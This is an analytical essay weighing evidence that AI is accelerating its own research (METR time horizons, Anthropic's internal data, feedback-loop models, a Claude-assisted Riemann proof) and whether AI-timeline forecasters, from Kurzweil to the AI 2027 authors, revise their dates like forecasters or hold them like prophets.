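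METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new version, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. The rate depends heavily on where the trend line starts. METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, or roughly sevenfold and seventeenfold growth a year. METR has since corrected its method, which lowers recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

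By spring 2026, METR could only put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, because it considers measurements above that level unreliable with its current tasks. METR uses a model's failures to estimate where its chance of success drops to one half, and a model that passes nearly every task has very few failures. Even for Opus 4.5, the upper end of the margin of error was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. To measure the newest models properly, METR would need many tasks that take experts days or weeks, and experts willing to spend that long on them.

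Even a reliable horizon wouldn't show what caused the progress, since companies were also buying more chips every year. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly. By contrast, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports a common argument that horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially. The reasoning is that a model able to plan and correct its own mistakes well enough to finish a job lasting weeks should also be able to finish one lasting months.

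### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. It acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so a bias in the models could affect both the work and its assessment.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it is a share of work, not a gain in speed. If those tasks used to take 26% of everybody's time and now take none, the other 74% still has to be done, so research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. For a larger speed-up, AI would also have to help people with the work they still lead.

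OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. A system that needs help can still be useful, but if AI is to replace researchers, the amount of help it needs matters as much as the length of the tasks it can do.

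Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave research questions from unpublished conference papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected the resulting research in both cases. Repeating one case with an OpenAI model ended similarly. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and people who have already answered a question may be strict judges of somebody else's answer. But the study shows that an agent can write all the code for a project without producing research that experts in the subject accept.

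Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, similarly argues in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic has demonstrated faster coding "entirely under human control", and that general intelligence will need new ideas. He is right that the coding figures don't show general intelligence, but AI can create a feedback loop by helping people build better AI, even if it can't work alone or do everything well. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* says that AI that can design its successor without people has not arrived and is not inevitable.

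The largest estimates of AI's speed-up come from staff surveys. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using its best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of judging such gains. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people have not necessarily become better at estimating their effect.

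Company records avoid the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues in a note that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies individual researchers have become more than twice as productive. The gain is much smaller than eightfold partly because people tend to produce more of anything that becomes easier to make, including code they once wouldn't have thought worth writing.

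### What METR found inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They reviewed scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and that METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

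METR relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

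The speed-up looks smaller the closer a measure gets to the quality of the finished models:

| What improved | By how much | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' own estimate of their productivity | about 12 times | Slack polls |
| Code merged per person per day | 8 times | Anthropic's figures |
| Productivity of individual researchers | over 2 times | Kwa's economic argument |
| Rate of progress on the index | 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 | METR's analysis |

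The rows use different baselines and cover different months, so ratios between them wouldn't be meaningful. But their order is what we would expect if much of the extra code adds little and much of the extra research adds little to the next model.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, while other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and seldom made important contributions alone. This fits the earlier calculation that work led by Claude could not have doubled the pace by itself.

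Other ways of analysing the scores gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less closely tuned to tests than other companies'. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real gains. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast.

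The public also can't examine most of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the findings harder to check, but defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would show other developers how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but outsiders must now rely on METR's testimony instead of a measurement they can repeat. METR's reputation gives that testimony considerable weight, though METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

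In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. METR's result is closer to this than it looks, because its figure of 1.9 includes every cause, not only AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

But the company's public statements were cautious. Its August risk report said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

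The margin of error is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Which side of 2 Anthropic is on matters only because its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably crossed that threshold.

### Would the loop sustain itself?

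*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether progress would keep accelerating without additional people or chips, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration.

In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link can hold back the whole process. If a 10% improvement in algorithms raised capability by 5%, and a 5% rise in capability sped up the search for algorithms by 2.5%, each link would have a strength of one half and the whole loop a strength of one quarter. As in the growth model, the feedback also has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

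Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI can sustain an acceleration in its own progress only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put the actual gain at about 9% since coding agents came out. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it has been getting stronger.

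The gap between 9% and 15% is larger than it looks because the gains compound. The index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. At 9% a point, research would become about 3.6 times as productive over the year, while the 15% threshold requires about 8 times.

The Slack polls allow a rough check with newer data. Employees reported twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. To meet the 15% threshold, productivity would have to double in about two months, the time the index takes to rise five points at the pace METR found. So even these generous self-reports probably fall short. But self-reports are poor evidence, and the 9% comes from the same kind of source. Two of the economists behind the model call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

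The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would need to be less than twice as strong. If both mean roughly the same thing by strength, their estimates of the shortfall differ by a factor of at least three, so neither is reliable as a precise measurement.

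Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons: AI could automate only short stretches of research, each advance makes the next one harder, and further progress will take exponentially more money and compute. He also saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up. He wrote that in September 2026 without seeing the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, and METR's findings weaken this part of his case considerably. They have less effect on his argument about diminishing returns, which the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support by observing that each unit of progress has cost more than the last.

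METR looked for shortages of ideas, compute or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months and found no strong evidence of any. It added that its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Even if there is no bottleneck, AI may not be speeding up AI research enough for a takeoff.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why the speed of progress is a poor guide to what comes next. In its model, a laboratory can advance quickly because its researchers are productive, without any self-amplifying feedback. It can also enter the self-amplifying stage before anyone notices an acceleration. If companies learn from each other's improvements, the industry as a whole can become self-amplifying even when no single company is, and METR's study of one company could not detect this.

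A paper on intelligence explosions that 22 researchers published on 28 September 2026 includes, according to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. METR's time horizon would reach a similar level by then if it doubled about every four months, the rate Anthropic gives in *When AI builds itself*. It would grow from 16 hours in spring 2026 to about 1,700 hours by mid-2028, or roughly ten months of full-time work. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would reach only about six weeks. Both calculations start from a lower bound, assume that the trend continues, and describe tasks that AI would complete only half the time.

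### What does the Riemann proof show?

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had worked out with Claude in about six weeks. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that a certain function can equal zero only in certain places, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread among the whole numbers. Many people considered the hypothesis the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

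Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ran several independent checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument.

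Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but not that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The verifiers therefore checked separately that the statement matched Riemann's and that Alpöge had added no unproven assumptions. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. This leaves very little doubt that the proof is correct.

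The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar result in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers, so he looked for a substitute in a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge chose the direction, but he says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean proof to 76,000 lines. That should help, although even a short Lean file doesn't explain why an idea works.

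In a statement that thezvi quoted, Yudkowsky called the proof the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind it to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compared the news to a company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which isn't yet a weapon but comes from a process that could produce one. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI now excels at, because both reward a tireless search through many promising ideas.

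Only 35 days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that a proof might come in about 2050. This surprise should make anyone who doubts that AI will soon do original AI research less confident that difficulty alone will prevent it.

The newsletter Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that the ability to solve problems like the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. It also traces the problem's symbolic status to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a machine turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis. But Bostrom's machine is already superintelligent, and proving the hypothesis is just its assigned goal. He wasn't claiming that only such a machine could find a proof. His story helped make the problem a symbol of superintelligence, but that status isn't evidence of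 how close superintelligence is.

Whether the skill carries over to AI research depends largely on how quickly and reliably people can check the results. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can mark the answers and developers can use those marks in training. Some AI research can be checked this way too, such as making a program produce the same output in less time, where a computer can measure the improvement immediately. But researchers may need scarce chips to test a new training method at full scale, and judging whether a research question is worth asking can take years.

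So the proof best supports Yudkowsky's claim for the parts of AI research that have a fast, trustworthy test. If those parts are enough to produce the next big improvement, the loop could accelerate. Otherwise, experiments could still limit the pace of AI research, even if Claude kept proving theorems that no person understands.

### Which links have people observed?

People have directly observed AI doing a large amount of useful work in AI research, especially writing code. They have also observed faster progress at one company, though outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, interviewed staff, weighed the remaining explanations, and inferred that AI caused most of the acceleration. Nobody has compared otherwise similar teams with and without the newest models. Such a comparison would test the causal link much more directly.

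Nobody has yet shown that the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating. Chalmers's argument also requires improvement in AI research to spread to other abilities, which is likewise inferred rather than shown. Cunningham and colleagues treat these other abilities as "broad" capabilities, which may improve slowly while "narrow" research skills improve quickly.

*Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, describes how some forecasters have nevertheless brought their dates forward since METR's report. Better data could show whether they were right to do so. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. OpenAI has since released figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, and has asked other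 companies to do the same. If several companies published such figures regularly, outsiders could see whether each gain was arriving sooner than the last.

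## Do the people who date AI milestones behave like forecasters or prophets?

Critics often use the word "prophet" for people who put a date on superhuman AI. The word can be just an insult, but it also suggests behavior that anyone can check for. Prophets tend to make claims too vague to score, or they never count their misses. They keep the same date whatever happens, or push it back each time it comes near. The date is also often just soon enough for them to live to see it. Forecasters make claims that other people can score, accept the scores, and change their dates when the evidence changes. Their dates should also not depend on how long they expect to live.

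### Just in time

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Austria called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds, and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two years matched in every case. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly (2007) turned this into a law named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, which is that most of the favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime.

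The evidence for the law is thin. Maes didn't keep her data. Kevin Kelly gathered predictions of the singularity and found that half placed it within the predictor's lifetime, but he assumed that everybody lives to 100. On that assumption, a forty-year-old can place the singularity anywhere in the next sixty years and still fit the law. As an innocent explanation, Kelly suggested that people find it hard to picture the world after their own death and so make predictions about the years before it.

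Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the idea on a much larger sample. Their database contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If people scattered their dates evenly over fifty years, 20% would fall within a ten-year window by chance.

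If people were hoping for rescue, older predictors should also expect a shorter wait, because they have less time left. *The Maes-Garreau Law*, by AI Impacts, a project that studies predictions about AI, reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted waiting time in the same collection. Age could therefore account for about 0.03% of the variation in waiting time (the square of the correlation).

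AI Impacts adds that the law may still hold for predictions about uploading, because uploading would save people from death directly and human-level AI would not. This is plausible, and Maes did look at predictions about uploading, but nobody can check it without her data. The law also explains the pessimists' dates poorly, since someone who expects machines to kill everybody gains no comfort from expecting it within their own lifetime.

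### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another piece of folklore, that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away. A date in that range makes a researcher's work seem important, but nobody can prove it wrong during the researcher's career. Of the 62 expert predictions in the database, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive.

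The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data had no column showing who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. As a result, Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

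| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The clustering remains, though it is strongest among people who work on general AI. They may be biased towards their own field, or they may have chosen it because they already expected results fairly soon. The groups are too small to support much more than that.

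Someone who keeps postponing a predicted date isn't necessarily dishonest. Suppose that every year brings the same 3.4% chance of a breakthrough. The median wait is then twenty years, however long researchers have already waited, so a researcher could have answered "twenty years" in good faith in 1960, 1980 and 2000. The chance of going sixty years without a breakthrough would be one in eight, so six decades of failure count against this view without refuting it. But the same view also implies a 16% chance of success within five years and an 18% chance that it would take more than fifty, which a researcher who says only "twenty years" leaves out.

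Armstrong and Sotala had a good reason, independent of their data, to expect AI predictions to be poor. Experts do best at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether a forecast was right, but someone who predicted in 1970 that AI would arrive in 1995 had to wait twenty-five years to check one prediction.

### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil has repeated the same two dates for decades. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his claim that AI will match people at everything they can do by 2029, with the singularity following in 2045. An older version of the first prediction was that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, convincing human judges in conversation that it is a person. He made that version easy to score in 2002 by betting on it against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under written rules and for a stake of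 $20,000.

Nobody could write such rules for Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045. He based that year on a calculation involving a billionfold increase in intelligence, and *Machines of Loving Grace* still quotes him as saying that people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by then. But according to The Independent's *AI Apocalypse?*, his latest book says "a millionfold". The two figures may not measure quite the same thing. But if the predicted increase can shrink by a factor of a thousand while the date stays the same, the date no longer seems to depend on the calculation that produced it.

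Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. Both dates fall outside the seventy-year lifespan Maes used but within the hundred years Kevin Kelly used. Whether Kurzweil, the most famous suspected example of the Maes-Garreau law, fits it therefore depends on how long we assume people live.

Kurzweil also has a track record of shorter-term predictions. In 2010 he graded 147 of them himself and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. The publisher's description of his latest book credits him with dozens of successes but gives no number for the failures. Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and they judged fewer than half to be true or mostly true. A later group graded the book's predictions for 2019 and judged about a quarter true or mostly true and more than half outright false.

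Much of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers' probably comes from wording. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. Dictation programs worked fairly well by then, but few people wrote most of their text that way. A grader who focuses on the technology will mark this prediction more generously than one who focuses on the word "most". *The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous Artificial Intelligence Predictions*, by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, uses the 1999 book as one of five case studies, and one of its general lessons is that experts tend to be overconfident. The volunteers also gave the twenty-year predictions worse grades than the ten-year ones. On that evidence, a date 46 years ahead in the same book's framework deserves less trust than either set.

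Kurzweil does poorly on the test of changing his mind, although his stubbornness seems more reasonable now than it once did. When he first named 2029, most AI researchers thought it far too early, but many forecasters have since moved towards his date, so he could say that he had no reason to change it. When a reporter asked whether AI was his religion, he eventually answered "Yes", but the rules of the bet will still decide whether he wins it.

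### How *AI 2027* got its dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*. In it, the AI systems of a fictional company, OpenBrain, take over the company's research during 2027 and far surpass people by the end of that year.

Kokotajlo already had a reputation at stake, because he had described in a 2021 blog post what he expected from AI over the following five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting nearly everything right but lists some exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy, both well before he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive. Scott Alexander, who wrote this assessment, also helped write *AI 2027*, so he is a friendly judge, but anyone can check his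 assessment against the 2021 post.

When the story came out, the year in its title was earlier than any of its writers' median forecasts. Eli Lifland, another of the writers, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028, and his colleagues expected things to take longer still. Lifland accepts that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, which is why Muehlhauser and Salamon had refused to tell a detailed one. He thinks the detail is still worthwhile because it gives people specific claims to argue about, but it also left thousands of readers with the earlier date.

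The story drew on a simulation of when AI would match the best human programmers. One method calculated when METR's time horizons would be long enough. Another started from the date when AI would reach the top score on a set of research engineering tasks, then added time for skills those tasks leave out, such as working on very large programs. The simulation also accounted for AI speeding up research along the way.

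In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) reviewed the code, which was only about 300 lines long. He mainly criticized the assumption that horizons might grow faster than exponentially. In that version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Suppose that the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take 5/0.1, or 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over four years wherever it starts. An AI system with a one-hour horizon needs 11 doublings to reach a year of full-time work, which takes about 34 months. A system with a horizon of three and a half seconds needs 21 doublings, which take about 45 months. Starting with a horizon a thousand times shorter therefore delays the result by less than a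 year, whereas with ordinary exponential growth the delay would be more than four years. The predicted date depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

An infinite horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because a system that could complete tasks of any length half the time would have an infinite horizon by definition, even with finite abilities. That is some reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't justify assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If each took 2% less, the whole series would take 250 months instead of 50.

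titotal had other complaints, including that the more elaborate method was worse than the simple one. Lifland released an improved model while titotal was finishing the critique, and titotal thought most of his objections still applied. He also said that the team had been open and helpful when he wrote to them. Even a sympathetic reply, *The practical value of flawed models*, calls the faster-than-exponential curve unjustified, and its author had set the probability of such growth to about zero when trying out the code.

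The two sides disagree most about whether to publish such a model at all. The AI Futures team argue that it was the least bad one available and that publishing it let people see where the dates came from, while titotal worries about people who base life decisions on a toy model. Both can be right. Publishing the assumptions let him find the mistake, which nobody could do with a date based on a feeling. But a simulation can also make a guess look like a measurement, and few readers will check 300 lines of code.

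### Grading the scenario

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario with events so far and found that progress on quantifiable measures had gone at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The team later revised this to "more like 75%". The scenario covers the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65% of its pace, the same events would take 51 months and finish in mid-2029. At 75%, they would take 44 months and finish at the end of 2028. Both dates assume that the percentage stays constant, even through the part of the scenario where AI speeds up its own development.

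The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that coding agents would score 85% in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the best Claude models scored 80% in August and 82% at the end of September, and called this remarkably close. That description is fair, although OpenAI has since concluded that the benchmark no longer measures coding ability well. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted, according to a comment published in Second Thoughts.

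The scenario did worst on how much AI speeds up AI research. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog, the team explained that they had set the starting value too high because METR had not yet published its trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI. By late 2025 they thought the real speed-up had reached about the level they had originally assumed for the beginning of the year, so it looked as if there had been no progress. The low grade therefore came mainly from a mistake about the starting value rather than about the rate of change.

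Kurzweil and the team both graded their own predictions, but only the team concluded that they had been wrong by a wide margin. They have also published a new model and a separate post explaining how their dates have changed. This is how forecasters should behave, even if their next dates turn out to be worse.

### What do larger groups expect?

Several organisations collect predicted dates from many people. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at the main AI conferences. Metaculus is a website whose users make forecasts and can revise them at any time. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of experts as well as superforecasters, who have an excellent record on shorter-term questions.

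| Who | What they expect | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | Most of the panel agree that general AI exists | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agree that general AI exists | 2050 |

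Much of the spread comes from the definitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) requires AI to outdo nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Its dates also assume that general AI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Their median date of 2050 therefore implies only about a 40% chance by then, half of the 80%, and their true median is later than the table suggests.

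Wording affects the answers even within a single survey. AI Impacts also asked researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and the median answer was 2116. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, yet the two answers are 69 years apart. Either researchers took "occupation" to imply something more than tasks, or they don't have a settled opinion.

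The dates have moved in both directions. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' median date for machines that do every task better than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Kokotajlo's dates moved later during 2025, and some forecasters have moved theirs earlier since METR's report on Anthropic. Forecasts of test scores have also missed in both directions. Forecasters expected more progress in 2025 than there was, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A group driven by enthusiasm would be expected to miss mainly in one direction.

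The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised nearly everyone. According to thezvi, Metaculus users were predicting a date of about 2035 a week before it appeared, and as recently as July they had predicted the 2040s. Their forecast was not as bad as it sounds. If the chance is the same every year, a median wait of nine years implies about a 7% chance each year and 0.8% in any forty days. Asked for the probability of a proof within forty days, Claude answered 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as "badly miscalibrated".

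In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate why some dates are so hard to predict. They distinguished progress that comes from a lot of steady work, which project managers can estimate quite well, from progress that depends on a new idea, which could be any distance away. If human-level AI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, forecasters should expect to be about as wrong about it as they were about the Riemann hypothesis, whether too early or too late.

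The most accurate date came from a piece of internet fiction, but one exact hit is weak evidence about the method behind it. On 20 July 2026 a poster called Myk dated the fall of the Riemann hypothesis to 21 November, the day two organisations certified the proof. The same story has Gödel's incompleteness theorem, proved in 1931, fall the following February.

### The flood of 21 December 1954

A critic might expect forecasters to cling to their beliefs when a date fails, as believers reportedly did in the most famous study of failed prophecy. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who believed that aliens sent her messages. The messages warned that a flood would destroy much of North America on 21 December 1954 and promised that a flying saucer would rescue her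 followers beforehand. No saucer came, and early that morning Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the psychologists, believers who had avoided publicity now began to seek converts. Festinger used the case to launch his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they see.

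In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that its central claims are false. The group had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had sent her prophecy to editors, at least one magazine had printed it, and the researchers' own notes describe members working hard to convert some visiting teenagers. The group broke up soon after the failure. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and she never defended the prediction in the two dozen volumes of her later teachings.

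The researchers had also helped produce the behaviour they reported. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failed prophecy, he criticised Martin's first explanation and walked out. When he came back and announced that his doubts were gone, she brightened and began to write the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer pretended to receive messages from aliens.

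Thomas Kelly makes a strong case about the recruiting and about Riecken, but a weaker one about what every member went on to believe. He found no record of Laughead or his wife formally recanting, so he relies on the fact that they kept writing about aliens without defending the flood prophecy. Aaron Gulyas, a historian quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thinks Kelly's article should have paid more attention to how their belief in UFOs deepened. One failed case study also does not refute the whole theory of cognitive dissonance. The psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones defends the theory in a reply summarised in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, pointing to thousands of later experiments and to the five conditions that Festinger and his colleagues set for belief to grow stronger.

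Other researchers studying failed prophecies mostly didn't find this burst of recruiting. Work on Jehovah's Witnesses, for instance, found that they made fewer efforts to convert people after a predicted date proved wrong. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Thomas Kelly argues that the most common result is that the group ends, and that scholars have missed this because groups that survive are easier to study. He finds that groups do better when they base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, rather than on their leader's revelations.

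So critics can't assume that people whose date has failed will double down. The remaining similarity is that Martin gave up her flood prediction but still believed in the aliens, much as a forecaster might drop the 2027 date and still expect an intelligence explosion. But Martin's only evidence for the flood was her messages, so when it didn't come, she had good reason to distrust all of them. Kokotajlo's date came from trends that other people measure. If he is off by two years, the trend was slower than he thought, but he still has the measurements as evidence. He would be in Martin's position if he stayed just as confident however slowly those trends moved.

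### What would a good score prove?

Forecasters can change a date in response to news and still be poorly calibrated. A calibrated forecaster is right about 70% of the time when she says 70%. In the week after the Riemann proof, traders on a real-money market raised the implied chance that somebody would settle another great problem, P versus NP, before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. They plainly responded to evidence, but that doesn't show that either price was right. thezvi called the jump an overreaction and thought the old price had been too low, though he had no strong opinion on the new one.

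Forecasters who revise often should not expect their estimates to fall on average. Suppose someone gives AI a 60% chance of arriving within the next fourteen years, by 2040. If the chance is the same every year, it is about 6% a year. After a year without AI, she should lower her estimate to about 57%, because less time is left. The 6% chance that AI arrives, raising her estimate to 100%, balances that fall on average. If she expects her estimate to fall even after allowing for that chance, she should lower it now. A forecaster who cuts her estimate by ten points every year is probably reacting too slowly, even if each cut looks reasonable on its own.

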